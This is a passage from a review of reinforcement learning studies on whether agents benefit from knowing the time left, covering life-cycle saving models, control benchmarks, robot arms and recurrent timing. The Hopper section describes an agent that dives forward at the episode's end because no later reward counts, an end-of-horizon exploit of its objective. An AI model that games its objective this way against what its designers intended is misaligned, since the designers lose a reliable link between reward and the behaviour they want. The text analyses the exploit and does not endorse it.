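The agent learns with neural networks that estimate the value of a situation and how that value changes with savings. Their inputs include the time, the household's savings and θ, but not the wage. The time input therefore shows both how much life is left and whether the wage has already fallen.

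The best plan follows from the same conditions as before. With periods numbered from 0, the last unit of each good adds β^t/c and the last unit of work costs β^t·θ·n, so

consumption of each good = β^t / λ

hours = w_t · λ / (θ · β^t)

Hill and colleagues give the same formula for hours but divide the consumption formula by the number of goods. This division does not follow from their stated utility, which adds the two logarithms, but would be correct if the utility averaged them. For the stated utility, the printed formulas together with the budget would put hours and consumption 29% below their best levels in every period, though the timing would be right.

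Under the corrected formulas with θ = 1, hours worked rise from 1.40 to 1.85 over the first ten periods, drop to 0.95 when the wage halves, and then climb to 1.25. Total consumption falls steadily from 1.42 to 0.80. The household builds up about 3.7 in savings before the wage cut and spends it all afterwards. It saves early and works less late only because of the wage cut. Within each half of its life, its hours rise because β(1 + r) is below 1.

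After about two minutes of training on a laptop, the agent's consumption differed from the exact answer by about 1% on average. Hill and colleagues point out that this is a demanding test because each period's consumption depends on savings from all earlier periods, so errors accumulate. An average error of 1% is also too small to be compatible with a 29% discrepancy, so the inconsistency is probably in the printed text rather than the experiment.

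The result shows that an agent with a time input can learn to prepare for a known change and finish with nothing left over. The researchers did not train the agent without that input, so their error figure doesn't measure how much it contributed.

### Working lives in Finland

Larger models replace the single wage with tax rules, benefits and pensions. They quickly become too big to solve exactly, which is the main reason for using reinforcement learning on them. When an exact solution is possible, it generally matches or beats the learned one in the simulations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

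*Deep reinforced learning enables solving rich discrete-choice life cycle models* (Tanskanen, 2020) presents a model of Finnish working life small enough to solve with both dynamic programming and reinforcement learning. Simulated people decide once a year, from age 18 to 70, whether to work, be unemployed or, once they are old enough, retire. Their utility is the logarithm of net income, minus a penalty for working. With that penalty, a full-time job at 1,800 euros a month is as attractive as 850 euros of benefits without work. Nobody can save, so the model covers decisions about work but not about saving.

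The agent observes its employment state, age, accrued pension, previous wage, current wage and the time since it last changed employment state. Age shows how far the agent is from retirement. The time since the last change helps determine whether an unemployed person qualifies for a benefit linked to past earnings.

The trained agent came very close to the exact solution from dynamic programming. Its consumption would have to be 0.08% higher to match that solution's lifetime utility, compared with 7.4% for an agent that acted at random. The trained agent made almost the same choices as the exact solution until retirement age while employed, but differed slightly starting at about age 55 while unemployed.

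The trained agent differed most clearly from the exact solution just before retirement. A year of work entitles a person to a year of earnings-related unemployment benefit, so in the exact solution many people alternate between work and benefits as retirement approaches. Employment therefore spikes in some years and drops in others. The trained agent produced a smooth employment curve instead. Tanskanen observes that learned policies generalize well from one state to another but may not tell apart states that need different actions. The agent could observe its exact age but still did not learn what to do in each year.

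In the model, a known date can also affect behaviour years in advance. When Tanskanen raised the minimum retirement age from 63.5 to 66, employment rose from about age 50 onwards. The total increase was about 105,000 person-years in the exact solution and about 94,000 with the trained agents. The figure for the trained agents is uncertain because employment varied between training runs with a standard deviation of nearly 18,000.

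A later version of the model, described in *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (Tanskanen, 2025), includes couples, children and a choice of weekly hours. Agents make decisions every quarter until age 75, and each observation covers 67 variables. One of them, "life left", directly measures remaining time. Others count down to marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and disability. These events happen at random, but each agent knows when the next one will come, which Tanskanen says makes the problem easier to solve. Agents can therefore prepare for events that would surprise a real household.

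In this version, people move rapidly from work to retirement at the minimum age of 64, much as Finnish statistics show. The known end of life is one cause, but the utility function also includes an extra preference for free time, which begins five years before the minimum retirement age for men and three years before it for women. Without this added preference, Tanskanen reports, more people in the simulation would work during retirement than in reality. Jobs in the simulation also become harder to find with age. These two features partly explain why the model fits the observed fall in work, so the fit can't show how much of the fall comes from planning for the time left.

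### Saving for retirement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Investment and Saving Strategy Selection* (Ozhamaratli and Barucca, 2022) describes agents trained to save in a simulation of nearly 30,000 people with different occupations. The simulation sets each agent's income. Each month the agent chooses what share to consume and how to divide the rest between accessible savings and a locked pension fund. The pension fund pays 1.25% a month and the accessible savings 0.25%, but an agent that loses its job can draw only on the accessible savings.

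It is unclear whether these agents see their age. The model description and settings summary both include age among the agent's observations, but the list of the network's input variables omits it. The network also has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, so an agent might be able to track time without an age input.

Ozhamaratli and Barucca found no obvious dependence of the saving rate on age. On average, though, consumption fell from 65% of income at age 21 to about 56% at 50, and was 57% at 64. These averages combine agents with different incomes and occupations, so they don't show that the agents were responding to age itself.

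Age may matter so little because the reward counts the monetary value of an agent's savings as well as its consumption. Since the agent is rewarded even for wealth it never spends, it has less reason to run down its savings towards the end, as with a bequest. Knowing how much time is left is therefore less useful to this agent than to the four-period household, whose unspent money is worthless.

Viard, Michaelides and Parpas (2026), in *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice*, come closest to a comparison of different ways to represent time. Their household works for 46 years, lives on a fixed pension for 35 more, and chooses each year how much to consume and how much of its savings to put in a risky investment. Its wealth should peak at retirement and then decline. The researchers solved the problem numerically and compared the solution with four designs, measuring each shortfall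 as an equivalent loss of consumption:

| Design | How it represents time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole life | Age and a retirement flag are inputs | 0.269% |
| Two networks | One for work and one for retirement, both with age as an input | 0.167% |
| One network per year | Each year has its own network | 0.127% |
| One network per year, with a penalty for implausible spending rules | Each year has its own network | 0.127% |

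The single network with age as an input already performed well, but late in life it saved too much on average and held too much of the risky investment. Viard and colleagues explain that a network trained on a whole lifetime at once gets only a weak learning signal about decisions in old age. The designs with one network per year avoid this by training backwards from the last year, so each network has to learn only one year's decision.

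With separate networks, nothing keeps neighbouring years consistent, and in about 3% of the situations tested, the unpenalized version spent less when it had more money. The penalty removed this fault without changing the overall loss. The designs also differ in size and training method, and each result comes from a single training run, so the differences in the table don't measure the effect of the time representation alone.

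All four designs use the date. Viard and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that ignores it and spends everything in hand each year. That rule lost 12.7%, mostly because it saved nothing, and a time-blind agent that adjusted its saving to its wealth could probably do much better. None of the household studies described here compares the same trained agent with and without its age, so they don't show how much the agents' performance depends on seeing it.

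### People who know how long they have

Experiments with people suggest that knowing the time left is not enough to plan well. Duffy and Li (2016), in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, gave 119 students at the University of California, Irvine simulated lifetimes of 25 periods. In each period, the students received tokens, consumed some by converting them into money, and saved the rest at 10% interest. Each extra token converted in the same period was worth less than the one before. The students knew the number of periods and their future income, and were warned in the instructions that tokens left after period 25 would be worthless.

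There was no discounting, so β(1 + r) was 1.1, as in the four-period example. The best plan again starts low and rises. Under the experiment's payment formula, a student should consume about 126 tokens in period 1 and more than 2,100 in period 25. On average, the students consumed about twice the best amount in the first three periods. This left them with too little later, and their consumption was furthest below the best plan around period 18.

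Overspending early leaves less for later even if a person makes no further mistakes. Duffy and Li therefore also recalculated the best plan in each period from the savings a student actually had. The students still spent too much early and too little late by this standard.

Each student played through four lifetimes. Average earnings rose from $8.10 in the first to $8.65 in the second, but were only $8.71 in the fourth, compared with $9.78 for the best plan. The students kept overspending despite the practice.

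A simple rule that ignores the clock gives a useful comparison. A student could convert each period's new tokens immediately and never save, which earns a different amount under each of the four income patterns:

| Income pattern | Earnings with no saving | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens for 17 periods, then 200 | $7.85 | $8.50 |
| 526 tokens for 17 periods, then none | $6.24 | $8.56 |
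| 4,644 tokens in period 1, then none | $0.77 | $8.31 |
| 465 tokens in every period | $8.66 | $8.70 |

With a steady income, the students earned only four cents more than they would have without saving, although they knew exactly how many periods remained. They did much better than the rule when their income was due to stop, so they did plan for bad times they could see coming. The main gain they missed was from letting early savings earn interest over a long life.

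Duffy and Li found that a model that mixed two types of people fitted the students' choices best. In about 36% of lifetimes, the student came closer to spending each period's income as it arrived than to following the best plan given current savings. In the rest, the student came closer to the best plan. Most students correctly spent everything they had in the last period. To do so, they only needed to know that it was the last period, whereas deciding how much to save in period 1 requires working back through 24 later periods.

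## Controlled experiments: trained agents with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues made the comparison missing from the household studies by training the same algorithm on the same tasks with and without the remaining time in the agent's observations. They repeated the training from the same ten random starting points in each case. The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), runs the current policy, estimates which actions did better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It also limits how much the policy can change in each update.

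### Taking risks when time is short

In a small task called Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue or overtake. Staying has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, a 10% chance of leaving it in place and a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, so without discounting, its expected return is its chance of getting there in time.

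Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying only 50%. With two steps left, the agent can stay now and, if that fails, overtake on the last step, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because a collision removes the second chance. From this slot, overtaking is therefore the better choice only on the last step.

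Backward induction gives the turning point for every slot:

| Slots to the exit | Overtaking is best with at most this many steps left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 11 |
| 9 | 12 |

If fewer steps remain than slots, the car can't reach the exit and the choice doesn't matter.

With a limit of 20 steps, an agent that always stays in the queue reaches the exit 75% of the time, one that always overtakes reaches it 35% of the time, and one that follows the table reaches it 87% of the time. A time-blind agent can stay in some slots and overtake in others, but with this limit no fixed choice for each slot beats always staying. With a limit of 12 steps, always staying succeeds 7% of the time, always overtaking 34%, and following the table 40%, so overtaking becomes the better of the two simple rules.

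The time-aware PPO agent learned to choose between the two moves based on its position and the time left, and Pardo and colleagues describe the result as optimal. The time-blind agent learned a fixed mixture of moves for each position. This mixture differed between training runs, and none was optimal. Better training could have removed the differences between runs, but it could not have made the time-blind agent perform as well as the time-aware one.

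### Nineteen control tasks

The main comparison covers 19 tasks from a standard collection of simulated control problems. In some, a jointed figure has to walk or hop, and in another the agent has to balance a pole. The time limit is 1,000 steps in every task but one, where it is 50. Both versions of the agent treated the limit as a real ending, so only reward earned before the limit counted.

With γ at 0.99, the two versions often improved at the same rate at first, and then the time-blind one levelled off, as happened with the two-legged walker and the humanoid. Pardo and colleagues explain that the problem grows as the agent gets better. A beginner falls over long before step 1,000 and rarely reaches the time limit, but a skilled walker reaches it often, so situations that look the same to it lead to different returns.

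The time-aware agents had a much clearer advantage at γ = 1, where training without the clock often broke down completely. This fits the example of the steadily walking robot, where a single value estimate is roughly right for most of the episode at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 1.

The values the agents learned in the pole-balancing task show the same thing. The time-aware agent quickly learned the correct curve, which fell towards zero in a straight line for γ = 1 and as an exponential decay for γ = 0.99. The time-blind agent slowly learned one average value for the whole episode. Judged against that average, the last few actions look far worse than expected, even if nothing was wrong with them, because no more reward follows when the episode stops. PPO then makes those actions less likely in every situation that looks the same.

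One objection is that Pardo and colleagues generally used published PPO settings and did not tune them for each version of the agent. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five tasks from the same collection. They warn that changing one design choice while holding related ones fixed can be misleading. They also found that rescaling the value estimates to a standard range had a surprisingly strong effect, which was crucial on two of the five tasks and significantly harmful on another.

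Raising γ from 0.99 to 1 makes the largest values about ten times bigger in a 1,000-step task, and this change of scale may explain part of the drop in performance at γ = 1. But the time-aware agents performed better under the same change and with the same settings, so scale alone can't explain the gap. Careful tuning might have narrowed it.

### The Hopper's dive

The most striking change in behaviour was in the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a photo finish. If the simulation continued, the dive would lead to a fall and the agent would lose all its later reward. Since nothing after step 300 counts, the agent gains extra distance without losing any reward.

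The dive is an *end-of-horizon effect*, a change of behaviour near the end of an episode that increases the reward only because nothing afterwards counts. The overtaking on the last step in Queue of Cars is another. In both tasks the agent takes a risk that would be foolish earlier, because the designers' objective rewards it. Whether the dive is clever or a fault depends on whether the designers really wanted the greatest distance in 300 steps.

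The time-blind agent did not learn to dive. With γ at 1, its training became very unstable, and it learned to hold its position, which earned it at least the bonus for staying upright. In the Hopper task, a clock therefore let the agent both learn to hop more reliably and time a move that is useful only at the end.

### Why time-blind agents often do well

Most reinforcement learning agents have no clock, and many perform well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The time limit may be so long that agents hardly ever reach it, as in the Atari benchmark games, where it is five minutes. The observation may contain clues to the time, such as the distance covered so far. The agent may rarely see the same situation at different times, so there is little for it to confuse. A low discount factor also hides much of the problem, as the results for γ = 0.99 suggest.

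Many agents receive several past observations at once or use a network that carries information from step to step, and this memory may let them work out roughly how much time has passed. Pardo and colleagues argue that adding the remaining time to the input is much simpler and makes it easier to see what the agent has learned. It can also make the task easier. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, the agent can learn a fixed schedule of actions from the clock alone.

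In other tasks the best action barely depends on the time. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller directly on a soft robotic neck that four tendons pull into position. Its 16 inputs were the tendon lengths, the forces on the tendons, the current pose and the target pose. They did not include the time, although each attempt stopped after five seconds. After two hours of training, the neck followed a test trajectory with average errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees, as precisely as with a controller engineers had built from a physical model.

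The reward there depended mainly on the distance to the target, so moving towards the target was right whether the agent had four seconds left or one. Raffin and colleagues did not train a version with a clock, so their result can't rule out a small benefit from one. It does show that a time limit alone is no reason to expect a time-blind agent to fail.

### A robot arm that works to a schedule

Later experiments distinguish the effect of showing an agent the time from the effect of giving it a reason to use that information. In *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Jia and Chen trained a robot arm to place and stack cubes, pour grains and open a drawer. They wanted one policy that could work fast when time was short and carefully when it wasn't.

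Their policy has two time inputs. One is the remaining time. The other, which they call the time ratio, sets how fast the remaining time runs down:

remaining time at the next step = remaining time now − step length × time ratio

If the fastest feasible time for a task is 3 seconds, the remaining time starts at 3. It reaches zero after 3 real seconds with a time ratio of 1, and after 6 with a ratio of 0.5. The policy needs both the remaining time and the ratio as inputs because 1.5 on the countdown could mean 1.5 or 3 real seconds. Operators can also change the ratio while the arm is working, which speeds up or slows down the countdown without making it jump.

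Training took four steps:

1. An ordinary policy learned to do the task, with no time inputs and no special reward for speed.
2. The same policy continued training with a success reward that grew with the time left over at the end. It still had no time inputs. The resulting fast policy gave Jia and Chen an estimate of the shortest feasible time.
3. A new policy with the two time inputs learned to imitate the fast policy. Jia and Chen added this step because attaching new inputs and simply carrying on with reinforcement learning can destroy skills the policy already has.
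4. The new policy then trained on schedules of different lengths. It lost reward for finishing early as well as for finishing late, and it had to keep within a limit on instability, which Jia and Chen measure as the total speed of the objects the arm is moving. The limit was tighter for slower schedules.

On the real arm, with the shortest schedule, the final policy was much faster than the ordinary one. The times are averages over ten successful attempts:

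| Task | Ordinary policy | Final policy | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cube in a box | 6.24 s | 3.25 s | 48% |
| Pouring grains into a box | 6.34 s | 4.21 s | 34% |
| Opening a drawer | 8.53 s | 7.03 s | 18% |

The arm saved this time by changing how it did the tasks as well as by moving faster. It slid the cube while closing its grip and released it in a motion close to a throw. It started pouring while still swinging the cup towards the box, and started pulling the drawer before its gripper had fully closed.

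However, seeing the clock did not produce these gains. Jia and Chen explain that the final policy learned its quick movements by imitating the fast policy, which had no time inputs. The table therefore compares a policy that had a strong reward for speed with one that didn't. In simulation at the shortest schedule, the final policy was about as quick as the fast policy, with 32% less instability.

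The time inputs matter more when the schedule changes. Jia and Chen gave the final policy twice the shortest time on harder versions of the tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Task | Ordinary policy | Final policy with twice the shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking one cube on another | 1 success | 9 successes |
| Pouring 40 grains into a cup, after training with one grain | 0 | 8 |
| Opening a drawer with 2 kg added | 6 | 10 |

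Given more time, the arm lined up the upper cube before letting go, shook the cup gently to release the last grains and pulled the drawer with slowly increasing force. Jia and Chen state that the peak noise also fell by more than 90% in all three tasks, but their measurements support this only for the cubes and the drawer. For pouring, the peak noise fell by 27%.

More time did not always help. In simulated pouring, very slow schedules left some grains stuck in the cup, so a moderate pace worked best. With extra friction on the drawer, moderate schedules gave the worst results. The policy had learned different strategies for different schedules, and some suited an unfamiliar situation better than others.

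### Seeing the time and having a reason to use it

Jia and Chen removed parts of the training one at a time to find out which part mattered. They tested each policy in simulation on four tasks, with 2,000 attempts per task, and compared success rates at each policy's best time ratio.

| Time inputs | Reward for punctuality | Limit on instability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The policy behaved much the same on every schedule |
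| Yes | Yes | No | It succeeded more often, but still tended to wait and then rush |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It succeeded most often and spent more of the time handling the object |

The policy with only the time inputs did about as well as an ordinary policy whose movements the researchers had slowed down. It often ignored the clock and sat idle before acting. The reward for punctuality encouraged the policy to finish on time, but the arm could still do so by waiting several seconds and then snatching the cube. The limit on instability discouraged this rush, and the policy then spread its work over the time available. Jia and Chen report that this increased the time the object spent moving by 62.2%.

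A test with disturbances gave the same ranking. In simulated stacking, the researchers pushed the cube sideways just before the gripper reached it and kept the original deadline. The ordinary policy's success rate dropped by 35.1%, and the policy with only the time inputs had similar trouble. The reward for punctuality improved recovery on relaxed schedules, but on tight ones the arm took far too long to recover. The full policy stayed closest to the schedule throughout.

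This result differs from the one on the 19 control tasks, where adding the remaining time was enough to improve performance, because the agents were trained on different objectives. Pardo and colleagues' agents earned nothing after the time limit, so the best action and the correct values both depended on the time left. Jia and Chen trained their comparison policies on an objective with no fixed end and treated the time limit as a cut-off. Under that objective, the best way to stack a cube is the same with five seconds left as with ten, so using the clock would not improve the policy. Both results are consistent with a clock helping an agent when its reward depends on the time.

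Jia and Chen did not train a policy with the reward for punctuality and the limit on instability but without the time inputs, which leaves a gap in the comparison. Such a policy could hardly succeed on varying schedules, because it could not tell a 5-second schedule from a 10-second one. The ordinary policy's results illustrate this in another task, where the arm had to hand an object to a vehicle that arrived on schedules of between 5 and 10 seconds. The ordinary policy succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and usually failed because it let go too early or too late. The full policy succeeded in all 10 and was off by 0.43 seconds on average.

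Jia and Chen also checked directly that the full policy used its time inputs. They froze a moment in the stacking task, changed only the time inputs and looked at the action the policy chose. With less time left, it chose larger and more aggressive movements. With a lower time ratio, it braked before grasping the cube, while a higher ratio made it slide towards the target. When time was short, its choice depended mainly on the positions of the gripper and the cube. With more time, it also depended on the cube's position relative to the target.

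How a policy distributes its time can matter as much as the total. In one test, the researchers kept the overall schedule fixed but ran the countdown quickly while the arm carried the cube and slowly while it grasped and stacked. This substantially reduced instability compared with a constant time ratio. The benefit was larger when the cube had further to travel, because the arm could save more time on the way and use it for the delicate grasping and stacking.

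### One trial or eight

A clock can also count attempts. An agent with several attempts at the same task has a reason to experiment in the first one, because it can use what it learns in the others. Suppose one option always gives half a point. Another gives either 1 point on every attempt, with probability 30%, or nothing on any attempt, and trying it once shows which. With a single attempt, the agent should take the half point. With eight attempts, it should start with the unknown option, which earns an average of 4.85 points in total, compared with 4 for never trying it. Its average score on the first attempt then drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

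In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for such a drop in an agent called AdA. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world where it has to work out hidden rules. In one task, it has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. Bringing the wrong pair together makes needed objects disappear. The world resets after each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, but AdA keeps its memory until the last trial is over.

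AdA observes an unusually full set of time features, including the number of trials left (up to five, with a separate signal for more than five), the seconds left in the current trial, the seconds until the last trial begins, and the length of the trials. On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, it scored higher in the last trial when it had more trials.

Yet the number of trials in an episode made no difference to AdA's score in the first trial. The researchers compared first-trial scores from episodes with one trial and episodes with eight. They sorted each set of scores from lowest to highest, and the two curves overlapped almost perfectly. If AdA had given up reward to experiment, the curve for eight trials should have been lower.

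Bauer and colleagues suggest that the first trial may require the same behaviour however many trials the agent has. In many of these tasks, the agent has to try out objects to earn anything, so it explores even when it has only one trial. Consistent with this, a separate agent trained only on single-trial episodes did no better than AdA with one trial, so AdA's training on longer episodes had not hurt its single-trial performance.

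The training method may also be at fault, because an agent can't use a trial count to plan ahead if its objective gives later trials very little weight. AdA learned from the rewards in every trial, not only the last, with a discount factor below 1. In the example with two options, an agent should never try the unknown option if it gives rewards one trial later less than about 57% of the weight of current ones, even if the trials go on forever. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that weight would be 47% for AdA's shortest trials (75 steps) and 5% for its longest (300 steps).

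Another doubt is that AdA had trained on episodes of one to six trials, so in the eight-trial test some of its time inputs had values that never occurred in training. It might have responded to a count of five or six but not to eight. Equal scores also don't prove equal behaviour, since AdA may have explored differently without earning less. The trial count did not affect AdA's first-trial score, but the reason is unclear.

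### Longer horizons and exploration

Changing the objective is another way to test whether a longer future encourages exploration. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model with reinforcement learning on two kinds of repeated task: choosing among three slot machines with different chances of paying out, and finding a goal on a grid while avoiding holes. The machines or grid stayed the same for a block of episodes, so anything the model discovered early in the block was useful later. The model received no bonus for exploring.

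After each episode, the block ended with probability 1/n, which made the average block n episodes long. The researchers tried four values of n and scaled the total reward so that random choices score 0 and an agent that knows the answer scores 1. They also ran two standard methods on the slot machines. *Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the machine with the best record so far but occasionally picks one at random. *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible payout for each machine based on past payouts and picks the machine with the highest draw.

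| Average episodes per block | Epsilon-greedy, slot machines | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Trained agent, slot machines | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Rentschler and Roberts take the trained agent's rising scores as evidence that it explores when the task repeats often enough. But scores also rise for the two standard methods, neither of which takes block length into account. Longer blocks leave more episodes to use a discovery, so any agent that learns from experience will score higher even if it explores no more. Reward is therefore a weak measure of exploration here. The researchers also recorded the trained agent's movements on one grid, where it visited many cells in early episodes and later kept to a few routes towards the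 goal.

Their test of the discount factor is more relevant to the question. They used one discount factor within episodes and another between them. With the between-episode factor set to 0, rewards in later episodes didn't count toward the agent's objective, so it should have stopped giving up reward for information. On the slot machines, its performance hardly changed. On the grid, it scored 0.41 with a factor of 0 and 0.67 with a factor of 0.9, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty.

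Rentschler and Roberts suggest that on the slot machines, the network's estimates vary with its recent experience almost as if drawn at random. This would make the agent explore by accident, in much the same way as Thompson sampling, a deliberate exploration method. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism. On the grid, where a discovery takes several correct moves in a row, accidental exploration appears less effective than an objective that counts later episodes.

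AdA could see how many trials remained, but its objective discounted the later ones. The agent in these experiments had a longer-horizon objective but no countdown. Each block ended at random with a constant probability, so a countdown was impossible and a count of past episodes would have been useless. To measure what the clock adds to exploration, researchers would have to use blocks of known length, give later episodes nearly full weight, and train one agent that sees how many episodes remain and one that doesn't.

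## Agents that keep time without being given a clock

Comparing agents with and without a countdown is most informative when the agents without one can't tell the time. Sometimes they can, and they may work it out from other parts of their observations, from memory or from their own movements.

### Observations that double as clocks

Any quantity that changes steadily during an episode can serve as a clock. If the walking robot covers exactly one centimetre per step and can observe its distance from the start, a reading of 400 centimetres means it has taken 400 steps. A fuel gauge works the same way in a vehicle that burns fuel at a constant rate, and so does a household's wealth if its income is certain.

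The accuracy of these clocks depends on how steadily the process behind them runs. Suppose the length of each of the robot's steps varies independently, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. After 400 steps, the errors partly cancel and the total distance is typically off by about 10 centimetres, so the robot can estimate the time to within about 10 steps. If a slippery floor instead slows it by 10% for the whole episode, its estimate will be 40 steps too low. The clock also changes during training, because a robot that learns to walk faster reaches the same distance earlier.

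An agent can also store information outside itself. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an agent that has no internal memory but can see a few memory bits and has extra actions that change them. Ten bits have 1,024 possible settings, enough to give each of the robot's 1,000 steps a different one. The paper treats this as a form of *stigmergy*, in which an agent remembers by changing what it will perceive later.

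*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) measured how much internal memory such clues can replace. Agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. A simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 weights per action that saw no path. Some of that advantage may come from the path pointing towards the goal rather than from any record of the past. The experiment also tested navigation rather than timekeeping.

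### Reproducing an interval

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues tested timing directly with a task that neuroscientists use on people and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and moves its gaze in small steps. It starts each trial looking at a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere. A red flash marks the start of an interval and a yellow flash marks its end. The agent's gaze must then reach the target after the same amount of time has passed again. The agent earns a reward if its timing is close enough, and the allowed error shrinks as it succeeds.

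The intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The researchers compared two agents that differed in one component. The *recurrent* agent had a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. The *feedforward* agent had a network that used only the current image.

The recurrent agent reproduced all ten intervals almost perfectly. It was also accurate on intervals it had not been trained on, both within and outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule instead of memorising ten durations.

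The feedforward agent also learned the task, but more slowly. Its responses to any one interval varied more, and the variation grew slightly less than proportionally with the length of the interval. It waited too long on the shortest intervals and not long enough on the longest, a pattern also found in people and monkeys. It also generalised less well to intervals it had not been trained on.

Deverett and colleagues then looked at how each agent kept time. In the recurrent agent, the overall activity of the LSTM rose steadily after the red flash and fell after the yellow one, much like an hourglass turned over at the yellow flash. It returned to its starting level after an interval equal to the one between the flashes. The agent's gaze stayed close to the centre during the first interval, so it was not using gaze position to measure time.

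The feedforward agent used the position of its gaze to keep time. After the red flash, its gaze followed the same path in every trial, so the point it had reached showed how much time had passed. At the yellow flash, its gaze switched to a second path, which took longer to reach the target if the gaze had already travelled further along the first. The agent needed only the current image to choose each movement. The researchers call this "autostigmergy" and cite a study in which rats trained to time an interval also developed fixed sequences of movements that filled it.

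The recurrent agent learned the task just as well when the researchers gave the LSTM random weights and never trained them, because the rest of the network learned to read the time from the LSTM's changing activity. But Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) found in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* that agents with untrained recurrent networks failed to learn a harder 3D timing task.

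### Memory that tracks time as a by-product

Recurrent agents may carry information about the time even if their task doesn't require it. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) trained agents on two tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify which of two signals had lasted longer. The second required memory but no timing. The agent saw one of two signals, waited, and then had to choose the one it had not seen.

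In both tasks, the network's activity contained information about elapsed time. Some units were most active at a particular moment in the delay, and others became steadily more or less active as it went on. The steadily changing units were more common in the timing task. Units that peaked at particular moments appeared even in untrained networks, so their presence alone doesn't show that an agent has learned to keep time.

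Lin and colleagues suspected that the agents tracked time in order to estimate value. Because of discounting, the coming reward is worth more as the delay runs down, so a network has to track the delay to predict that value, even though the correct choice never changes. To test this, the researchers trained agents with separate networks for value and policy. Many of these agents failed to learn the task. In those that learned it, the steadily changing units appeared in the value network but hardly at all in the policy network.

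Many standard algorithms, including PPO, estimate values during training. Giving an agent trained this way a recurrent network may therefore give it a rough clock, whether or not the clock affects its actions.

### Keeping a beat

Agents can also mark a regular interval without counting upwards. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent performing an interval timing task*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed LSTM agents a video one frame at a time. Separate agents learned to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame. They gained a point for each correct mark and lost one for each wrong or missed mark. An episode contained five intervals, so the maximum score was 5.

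In the agent that had to mark every fourth frame, most memory units developed an oscillation with a period of four frames. The units with the most influence on the decision to mark a frame oscillated most strongly, and they peaked on the frames that earned a reward. Agents trained on the other intervals developed oscillations that matched those intervals. In a variant where a red frame signalled the start of the task, the strong oscillation at the right frequency appeared only after that frame.

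Once trained, the agent could keep time without the video. It scored 5.00 on a blank video, 4.35 on a sequence of random frames, and between the two on other videos. But agents trained from the start on blank, unchanging or random frames failed to learn. Pednekar and colleagues infer that the agent needs a coherent video to develop its clock but can then run it internally. They gave these agents the same amount of training as the original, so longer training might have worked.

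### Cooking without a timer

The same group argues that earlier timing studies helped their agents through rewards that depended explicitly on timing or cues that changed with time. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) try to remove this help in simulated cooking tasks. An agent on a small grid puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it. It can see the layout, its own position, what it is carrying and whether the oven is on, but not how long the oven has been on.

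The researchers trained three types of agent with PPO. The first was a feedforward network with no memory. The second used an LSTM, and the third used a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which is modelled more closely on biological neurons. The recurrent agents had 8, 125 or 256 memory units.

In the basic task, the soup takes a fixed time to cook, between 4 and 24 steps, and the oven doesn't show when the soup is ready. There is no penalty for checking too early, so the memoryless agent started checking almost as soon as the oven came on and kept checking until it got the soup. The larger recurrent agents waited before checking, and waited longer when the cooking time was longer, though they didn't always check at the right moment. Both approaches delivered the soup, so success at a task with a hidden delay doesn't prove that an agent is keeping time.

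A second task removes this shortcut. The oven cooks for either a short or a long time, then shows that the soup is ready. The agent has to deliver the soup to one counter after the short time and to another after the long one. Pednekar and colleagues tested 14 pairs of durations, ranging from 6 and 8 steps to 2 and 32. The table gives the share of runs in which agents learned to deliver soup and, of those runs, the share in which they told the durations apart.

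| Agent | Learned to deliver soup | Told short from long |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 100% | 8.3% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
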